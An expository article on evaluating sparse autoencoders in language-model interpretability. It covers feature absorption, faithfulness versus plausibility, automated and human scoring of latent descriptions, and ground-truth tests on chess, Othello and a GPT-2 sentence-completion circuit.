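# Testing interpretability methods against known answers, practical tasks and human judgement

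## Sparse autoencoders, and why their output is hard to check

Interpretability research studies what neural networks represent internally and how they compute their outputs. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. These models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token is represented by a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers who have the model's weights can record every activation. But the numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher who claims that some pattern in them represents "mammal" or "French text" has no reference to check the claim against.

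The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for finding such patterns. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one concept the model uses. Researchers have proposed many ways of training SAEs, but it is hard to tell whether a new method produces a better dictionary than earlier ones.

### Features and superposition

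In language models, a concept can rarely be found by looking at a single neuron (one entry in the vector), because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as few features are present at once.

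Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as about 0.3 on each neighbour.

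Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that large-scale superposition in language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can have mixed responses even when there are no more features than neurons, and an SAE can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, which they admitted is slightly circular. None of the three gives a way to list the features of a particular model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. An SAE produces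 one such estimate.

### The autoencoder and its training choices

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on a large stock of activations copied from one place in the model under study. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version in three lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

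The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation $x$ and computes $h$, which has one entry per latent and many more entries than $x$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each latent either fires with a positive strength or does not fire. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each latent fires, plus a constant. The third line is the loss, which training minimises. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error, and its second term penalises firing. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

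Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, low. The penalty adds up firing strengths instead of counting active latents because a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so the training algorithm could not use it to adjust the weights. Barez and colleagues describe two consequences. First, latents tend to fire too weakly even where their concept is clearly present. Second, designers usually fix every decoder direction at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the firing strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

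Later designs mostly change how the SAE selects which latents fire. The ReLU SAE follows the formulas above. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, an average of $k$ per token, so some tokens can use more than others. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation from its own latents alone, which pushes general concepts into the small inner ones.

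Four other choices matter as much as the design. The first is width, the number of latents, which Karvonen and colleagues set to roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. The second is L0, which is controlled through $\lambda$ or $k$ and which they varied from 20 to 1,000. The third is the amount of training data, counted as the number of tokens whose activations the SAE sees. The fourth is the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. According to Barez and colleagues, changing only the seed can produce a substantially different dictionary.

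### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Most proposals for better SAEs have mainly reported a lower reconstruction error at the same L0. Both quantities are easy to compute and need no labels, but they are proxy metrics for the quality researchers care about. Karvonen and colleagues argue that these metrics cannot establish whether one SAE is better than another.

If width were unlimited, the dictionary could hold a separate direction for every distinct activation the model ever produces. Each token would then activate exactly one latent, whose direction and strength would reproduce the model's activation perfectly. The error would be zero and L0 would be 1, its lowest useful value, but the dictionary would be a lookup table. It would have one latent for the word "bank" in one sentence and another for the same word in the next, with nothing to connect them.

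Researchers often put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation and check how well the model still predicts the next token. The lookup table would pass this test too, because its reconstruction is identical to the original activation and so the model's predictions would not change. Real SAEs have limited width and never become full lookup tables, but a wider and sparser SAE can improve both its reconstruction error and its L0 by becoming more like one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between error and L0 as a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

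Barez and colleagues discuss a second difficulty, which they call identifiability. Even if activations are sparse sums of true features, several different sparse sums can give the same activation when the features' directions overlap a lot, so reconstruction error can't be used to distinguish them. Barez and colleagues think such overlap is probably unavoidable in language models.

### Feature absorption

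Sparsity can also distort a dictionary that looks sensible. Every pig is a mammal, so whenever a model represents "pig" it presumably represents "mammal" too. A reader would want one latent for each concept, with both firing on the word "pig", but merging them gives a lower loss. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length one at right angles to each other, and each is present at strength 1. With one latent for each concept, the penalty on "pig" is $2\lambda$. If the pig latent instead points halfway between the two directions and fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, while the mammal latent stays silent, the reconstruction is exactly the same but the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Merging adds no error because the mammal feature is present whenever the pig feature is. The dictionary ends up with one latent that represents "pig" and "mammal" together, and another that fires only for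 mammals other than pigs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and produced it on purpose. They built artificial activations from four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

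Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. They relied on probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from activations, or from a handful of latents. Ablation means setting a latent or another component to zero, or to some other fixed value, and measuring what changes in the model's output. The model's task was to name the first letter of a word. One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S, and it agreed well with the true labels (an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.81). But it did not fire on the word "short", while a different latent that responds to "short" in its various spellings did. Ablating this second latent weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more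 than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed from it the direction that their probe had found for "starts with S", which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information.

Neither the probe nor ablation would have been enough alone. A probe shows that an activation contains information, but not whether the model uses it. Ablating a latent tests whether the model uses it, but a small effect can mean that other latents carry the same concept. Together, the two methods gave strong evidence of absorption for one word in one SAE. Chanin and colleagues then detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the width or the L0 did not remove it.

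### Plausible and faithful explanations

The label "starts with S" would have convinced anyone who looked through the words that activated the latent, but it was partly false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation for the forecast is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no reason to doubt a false account that has legal consequences.

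They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against answers people wrote in advance, since those answers reflect what people think the model ought to do. This also matters for probes, because the labels for "starts with S" come from people, and a model might sort words in a way that nobody has thought to label.

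Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the explanations that look better, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg call the case extreme, but any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same benefit.

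They do not insist on the strict form of their standard, which would be hard to meet because every explanation simplifies, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather judge how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. This is reasonable for an SAE latent, because a detector that misses "short" may still be good enough for some purposes but useless for others, such as catching every instance of a rare and harmful behaviour.

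### Kinds of evidence

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into experiments where real users do their real work (doctors making diagnoses, for instance), experiments where ordinary people do simplified tasks, and measurements that use a formal proxy and involve no people. Sparsity is one of the proxies they mention. They think a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people can use. SAE researchers have largely worked in the reverse order, optimising error and L0 first and examining afterwards how useful the gains were.

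The evidence on SAEs falls into three kinds. First, people or a language model can read the text on which a latent fires and judge whether it has a common theme. Such judgements are quick to collect for thousands of latents, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they measure plausibility. Second, researchers can test an SAE where the right answer is fixed independently of it, as Chanin and colleagues did with their four artificial features. This known answer, or ground truth, lets them check directly whether the SAE found what was there, though a method that succeeds on four simple features may fail on a language model. Third, researchers can compare an SAE with other methods on a practical task, such as classifying text or steering what a model writes. Success there is useful in itself, but it can come about for reasons unrelated to the model's real features, as with the highlighted punctuation.

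With any kind of evidence, the measurements can be unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it tracks the quality it is supposed to track. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Reconstruction error is similar, since anyone can recompute it from the same SAE and the same text, but the lookup table shows how far it can be from what researchers want to know. Poor reliability is a problem when researchers compare two ways of training an SAE. If retraining with a new seed shifts a score by more than the gap between the two methods, nobody can confidently credit the gap to the methods, as Barez and colleagues point out.

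Researchers still disagree about how strict a standard an interpretability claim should have to meet. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that a test could refute, that hold up across repeated runs and shifts in the data, and that predict a model's failures before anyone observes them. In their view, claims about SAE features often fall short. Pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction may change the model's behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat transcripts but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

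Barez and colleagues propose scoring methods on five dimensions, including stability, causal validity and whether people can understand and use the result, and argue that no single dimension is enough. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, instead propose five tiers, each requiring stronger outside evidence than the one below. Blind evaluation by experts, with deliberately wrong explanations mixed in, is in the second tier, tests with known ground truth are in the fourth, and new experiments that confirm a method's predictions are in the fifth.

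These proposals overlap considerably, but they differ on the role of human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep it out of any test of faithfulness, while Sanchez and Yu include it in theirs and rely on blinding to control the bias. There is also no settled standard for what counts as a pass. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their scheme may lack theoretical grounding, and the method that Sanchez and Yu hold up as a gold standard uses decision trees to analyse biological data.

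## Rating how well a latent can be described in words

The simplest way to interpret a neuron or a latent is to read the passages on which it fires most strongly. If the top twenty all concern tax law, the reader labels it "tax law". This is quick, but the reader picks the label after seeing the passages, and a determined reader can find a theme in almost any twenty. The top passages may also differ from the more numerous ones on which the latent fires weakly.

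A stricter approach gives readers a task they can fail. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces this approach to the word-intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models. These programs group the words of a document collection into themes. A participant sees several words from one theme and one that doesn't belong, such as "referee, striker, recipe, stadium, goal", and has to find the intruder. If people reliably choose "recipe", the theme makes sense to them. The test doesn't require anyone to describe the theme, and the success rate of guessing is known in advance.

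An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, far too many for people to describe by hand. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models to write a description of each latent and then check it. The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires after reading its description.

### From simulation to detection

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, credit a scoring method called simulation to Bills and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description and a passage, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. The prompt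 for a similar test in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) includes the example of a neuron that identifies vowels. For the letters a to f, the right answer is 10 for "a" and "e" and 0 for the others.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. This fits the idea that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, but a low score can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or misapplied a good one. Feldhus and Kopf point out that high scores are ambiguous too, because the simulating model may do well through its own ability to spot patterns.

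In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with simpler tests. An SAE latent is inactive on nearly every token, so the task is mainly to predict whether it fires at all. In their detection test, a language model reads a description and decides, for each passage, whether the latent fires anywhere in it. They used 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its range of firing strengths, and 100 that do not. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether the latent fires on them. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

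They estimate that detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and that simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the description was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it accurately described the tokens on which the latent fired. The rank correlation with these ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So detection agreed with people about as well as simulation did, at a fraction of the cost. But a correlation of 0.59 still allows many disagreements about individual latents. The comparison is also loose, because people judged how well a description fitted a text whose activations they could see, while the language model had to predict the activations.

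### SAEBench's version and its arithmetic

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the detection test for SAEBench. They score 1,000 latents from each SAE, leaving out any that never fire, and use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. For each latent, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program collects the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and adds others sampled with a probability proportional to firing strength.
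2. A language model reads these passages, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a description.
3. The program shuffles together 14 unmarked passages: 10 random ones, 2 on which the latent fires most strongly and 2 sampled by firing strength.
4. The judge reads the description and lists the passages on which it expects the latent to fire. The score is the share of the 14 that it sorts correctly.

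Suppose the latent fires on none of the 10 random passages. A judge that always answers "no" is right about those 10 and wrong about the other 4, so it scores 10/14, or 71%, without using the description. A perfect judge scores 100%, so the useful range is about 29 points wide, and each mistake lowers the score by about 7 points.

This only matters if the judge is allowed to answer "no" for every passage. The prompt in *C$^{2}$R* (2026), for a test of the same kind with 15 passages, allows this by having the judge list the numbers of the passages it picks or write "None". Forbidding "None" would make little difference, because a judge that had to name exactly one of SAEBench's 14 passages, and picked it at random, would still average 68%.

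The table shows how several judges would score, again assuming that the random passages are all silent. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing passages and on silent ones.

| Judge's behaviour | Firing passages found (of 4) | Silent passages wrongly listed (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 71% | 50% |
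| Finds only the two strongest | 2 | 0 | 86% | 75% |
| Finds all four, with some false alarms | 4 | 4 | 71% | 80% |
| Always answers "yes" | 4 | 10 | 29% | 50% |
| Makes no mistakes | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A description that is too broad but matches every firing passage can thus score the same 71% as no description. Balanced accuracy gives these two cases different scores. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, uses it for its fuzzing score. Paulo and colleagues instead use equal numbers of firing and silent passages, so always answering "no" scores 50%.

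The baseline depends entirely on the mix of passages, and published accounts of the mix differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes its test as following SAEBench's defaults, but lists 2 random passages and 10 sampled by firing strength, the reverse of Karvonen and colleagues' numbers. With the 2026 paper's mix, always answering "no" would score 14% and always answering "yes" 86%. The difference may be a reporting error, but if not, scores from the two versions can't be compared.

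The assumption that a latent doesn't fire on random passages also holds better for some SAEs than for others. On average, a latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by width. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, that is about one token in 800, so most short random passages won't contain a firing token. With 4,000 latents and an L0 of 640, it is about one token in six, so almost any passage will contain one. "No" is then often the wrong answer for the random passages too, and the 71% baseline no longer holds. If two SAEs differ in L0 or width, the gap between their scores may therefore be partly due to different baselines.

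### Why the score rarely separates SAE designs

Karvonen and colleagues report that it has been difficult to show statistically significant differences between SAE designs using automated interpretability scores. They cite earlier work from Anthropic in which most designs scored about the same, although they all beat the standard ReLU SAE. In their own results, however, the score rises with width and the amount of training, and it tends to be higher when L0 is low.

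The narrow range partly explains this. If a better design let the judge identify one more firing passage for every three latents, the average score would rise by only about 2.4 points. Averaging over 1,000 latents could in principle reveal a gap that small, though the score also varies from run to run. The bigger problem is that the test is insensitive to several ways one dictionary can be better than another.

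Random passages are easy to reject. If a latent fires on "bank" only in the financial sense, the descriptions "the word bank", "banks as financial institutions" and "money" would all lead the judge to reject a random passage about football. To tell these descriptions apart, the test would need near misses, such as a passage about a river bank. Without near misses, a precise latent and an imprecise one can both get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of passages where the latent doesn't fire needs more work.

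Feature absorption is also hard to detect this way. The latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but failed on "short", would probably get the description "words starting with S". The 4 firing passages can't show that it misses "short", because they are taken from places where it fires. A random passage could, but only if it contained "short" and no word that the latent fires on. An SAE with severe absorption can therefore score almost as well as one with none.

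The score also measures each latent separately, so it can't show whether the latents together make a good dictionary. A wider SAE can split one general concept into many narrow ones, each of which may be easier to describe than the original. This may partly explain why scores rise with width. Extreme splitting would lead towards the lookup table, whose latents would be very easy to describe but would give a researcher almost no information.

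Finally, the score depends on both the quality of the latent and the skill of the two language models that write and judge its description. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller judging model gives lower scores and a larger describing model gives higher ones. If these models often make mistakes on all kinds of latents, the mistakes can hide a modest difference between two SAEs.

### Descriptions that fit the examples but not the latent

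A description can match all the passages a reader has seen and still be wrong about the latent. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called one form of this the interpretability illusion. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and found neurons whose top passages seemed to show one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its top passages can share a theme that the neuron does not respond to elsewhere. Checking a description on several kinds of text helps guard against this, whereas a test that takes its description and its 14 passages from the same source can't reveal the problem.

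Relying on the strongest passages causes a similar error within a single collection. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from the strongest passages with descriptions written from passages across the whole range of firing strengths. The first kind were concise and specific, and helped the judge reject silent passages, but they missed many passages on which the latent fired weakly. The second kind covered more of the range but were sometimes too broad to mean much. Scoring only the strongest passages would have hidden the first kind's weakness. SAEBench reduces this risk by including passages sampled by firing strength, but it includes only two per latent, and the sampling still favours strong firing.

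In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had produced. They treated each description as two claims. The first is that the neuron fires on all texts that match the description and on no others. The second is that the neuron carries the described concept in the model's computation, so changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates on the first claim, and tests of the second found little or no causal effect. Paulo and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual scores poorly predict the effects of intervening on a neuron. The error rates may not carry over to SAE latents, which are often easier to describe than neurons, but any test that only measures how well a description predicts firing still does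 not check the causal claim.

Low scores can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, where chance is 0.5. The latent had no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, but activating it made the model write words about reputation. They developed an intervention score to find such cases. To compute it, they change a latent while the model writes, give the resulting text to a second language model, and measure how much the change raises the probability that the second model assigns to the proposed description. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that look meaningless from their inputs are easier to describe by their effects.

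An agent that runs its own experiments can catch some of these errors. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that proposes competing descriptions and writes new prompts to test them. They report that this gives better descriptions than a single reading of top passages. But a better description doesn't help if the latent matches no feature of the model, and even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can yield latents that look plausible.

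### The case for human judgement, and a test without descriptions

There is still a good argument for asking people, because researchers train SAEs to help people understand models. A latent that nobody can understand is of little use for that, however accurately it matches the model's computation. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability and accept language models as judges only to the extent that they agree with people.

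This conflicts less with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement than it seems to, because the two positions are partly about different things. When a person predicts where a latent fires, the recorded activations determine the right answer, so someone who believes in a false theme will make mistakes. The test therefore measures more than plausibility. It can show that people understand when the latent fires, but not whether the model uses a matching feature. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies fully to the claim that it does.

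If a description is meant to help people understand a latent, its form matters as well as its accuracy. Free-form sentences can be vague and inconsistent, so Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced them with descriptions in a small structured language. These were as accurate as free-form sentences but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a latent responds to.

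Paulo and Belrose go further and remove the description. In their view, it adds choices of prompt and model that affect the score but have nothing to do with the latent. Using a description also assumes that a latent's meaning must fit into a sentence, but a person may recognise a pattern without being able to name it.

They adapted the word-intrusion test to whole passages. The evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlights mark the firing tokens in the four and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The latent's score is the share of trials in which the evaluator finds the intruder. Guessing gives 20%, so the useful range is 80 points wide, compared with 29 in SAEBench's test.

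Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 56 latents from four SAEs trained on the very small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of firing strengths. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The rank correlation between their scores and those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85, well above the 0.59 for detection. Some of this improvement probably arises because the people and the model were doing the same task. The choice of model still matters. The ordinary correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude but only 0.64 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

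The two human raters also agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents, although each latent had only three to five trials. But they had designed the test themselves, and these results don't show that other readers would agree as closely. The highlighting may also reveal the intruder, since randomly chosen tokens can look arbitrary even to someone who has not worked out what the other four passages share. Because the intruder is an unrelated passage, the test seldom requires a fine distinction, a weakness it shares with SAEBench's random controls.

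A variation of the intruder test measures how a latent's meaning changes with firing strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength from the others. If latents only marked a concept as present or absent, strong and weak passages should look alike, and success should stay near chance, or 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. Strong and weak passages therefore often look different, and a label based on the strongest may not apply to the rest.

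It remains unclear whether the intruder test distinguishes between SAE designs any better than detection does. Paulo and Belrose used the TopK design with the same $k$ for all four SAEs. Their agreement figures therefore show how well a language model can stand in for a person, but not whether the better of two training methods would score higher.

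## Features known from the task: chess, Othello and a sentence-completion circuit

Tests based on descriptions can show that people understand when a latent fires, but they don't include a list of the features an SAE should have found. Board games come close to providing one. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. Both models learned only from lists of moves. But keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict legal moves, and anyone can work out the true position by replaying the game.

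In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model from 16 million games between people. Both have eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes that could predict the state of the board from these activations.

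Karvonen and colleagues turned the board into a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". This gives 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece, counting colour, on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king).

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its firing strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest strength it reaches in the data. Its precision for a property is the share of positions with the latent on in which the property holds. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the latent is on. The F1 score combines the two:

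$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For each property $g$ in the list $G$, coverage takes the best F1 that any latent $i$ reaches at any threshold $t$, and then averages over the properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list every property that each latent indicates with at least 0.95 precision. In 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent that has it listed is on. The score is the F1 between the predicted and true boards at the best threshold, ignoring empty squares and averaged over positions.

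Suppose a board has only two squares, A and B, and each holds either my disc or my opponent's. There are four possible positions, all equally common, and four properties (A is mine, A is the opponent's, and the same for B). If each latent fires at a single strength, the threshold doesn't matter. Four possible dictionaries score as follows:

| Dictionary | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
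| One latent for each property | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One latent for each whole position | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two latents: "at least one disc is mine", "at least one is the opponent's" | 0.80 | 0 |
| One latent that always fires | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second row, the latent for "both discs are mine" has a precision of 1 for "A is mine". It doesn't fire in the position where A is mine and B isn't, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Reconstruction is still perfect, because whichever latent fires gives the contents of both squares. In the third row, the latent for "at least one disc is mine" fires in three positions, and A is mine in two of them. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8, but its precision is too low for it to contribute to reconstruction.

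Coverage alone therefore can't distinguish a dictionary that identifies every position from a latent that carries no information. Reconstruction can, but it gives a perfect score to the second dictionary, which is a lookup table. A lookup table would do much worse on a real board, because few positions after the opening recur between games, so most of the latents that fire in the new games would have nothing on their lists.

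### p-annealing

The same paper proposed a training method called p-annealing. It starts with the standard penalty on firing strengths and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents:

$$\lambda \sum_i h_i^{\,p}, \qquad p \text{ falling from } 1 \text{ to } 0.2$$

At $p = 1$ this is the standard penalty, and as $p$ approaches 0 every active latent adds about the same penalty, however strongly it fires. When $p = 1$, one latent firing at strength 1 and two latents firing at 0.5 both give a penalty of 1. When $p = 0.2$, the single latent's penalty is still 1 but the pair's is about 1.74, so training pushes towards using fewer latents. Reducing a latent's strength from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty by 1 at the start of training, when $p = 1$, but by only 0.07 at the end, when $p = 0.2$, so latents are less prone to firing too weakly.

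The method holds $p$ at 1 for a while, then lowers it steadily toward 0.2, because starting with a low $p$ makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. It adjusts $\lambda$ along the way so that the overall strength of the penalty doesn't jump.

### Scores on the two games

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, using the standard design and the Gated SAE, each with and without p-annealing. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to choose which latents fire and another to set their strengths. The table gives the best scores for the contents of the squares. The random network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights.

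| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly picked up something the models had learned, though the probes, which were trained with labels, did better. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents represent a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. The chess figures are less certain than the Othello ones because an appendix to the paper gives lower scores for the best chess SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.

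The random network also shows which properties make a poor test. For "the player to move has a queen", an SAE reached a reconstruction score of 0.95 on the random chess network and 0.97 on the trained one. For castling rights, the scores were 0.75 and 0.98. These properties correlate with the move number or with particular symbols in the text, so an SAE can score well on them even if the network has learned nothing about the game. Pieces on their starting squares cause the same problem, and the researchers left them out. If they had included these pieces, an SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, would have scored 0.52 instead of 0.01.

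Doubling the width of the SAEs from 4,096 to 8,192 improved coverage and board reconstruction, but made no difference to the older measurements (L0 and how well the model predicts moves from the reconstruction). Standard SAEs scored higher when trained with p-annealing. With it, they had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per pass. SAEBench later included p-annealing in its comparison of SAE designs on language models.

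*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used the same two metrics and found no clear difference between Matryoshka, ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs when L0 was 150 or less. Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse at higher L0, possibly because 150 active latents is already a lot for an activation of 512 numbers. The similar scores might mean that the designs are equally good, but the contents of single squares are also a poor test of the Matryoshka design's intended advantage, which is keeping general concepts separate from specific ones.

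### A supervised dictionary for a language task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) looked for known features in GPT-2 Small, a model trained on ordinary text, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers also use this task to test methods for finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task.

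Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of this circuit in 2023. It consists mainly of attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads detect which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Others pass on a signal to ignore that name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

Based on this account, Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first. They then built a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation $a$ from the example sentence is then approximately

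$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object = Mary}} + u_{\text{subject = John}} + u_{\text{object first}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's. The dictionary shows how good a sparse description of this task can be, so an SAE's scores can be judged against it.

One kind of SAE was trained only on sentences of this type, and another on general web text. The researchers compared both with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

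**Approximation.** The researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". They also removed the reconstruction and kept only what it had missed, which should destroy the preference if the reconstruction contains everything relevant. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained on the task were significantly worse but still usable, and those trained on web text were worse still.

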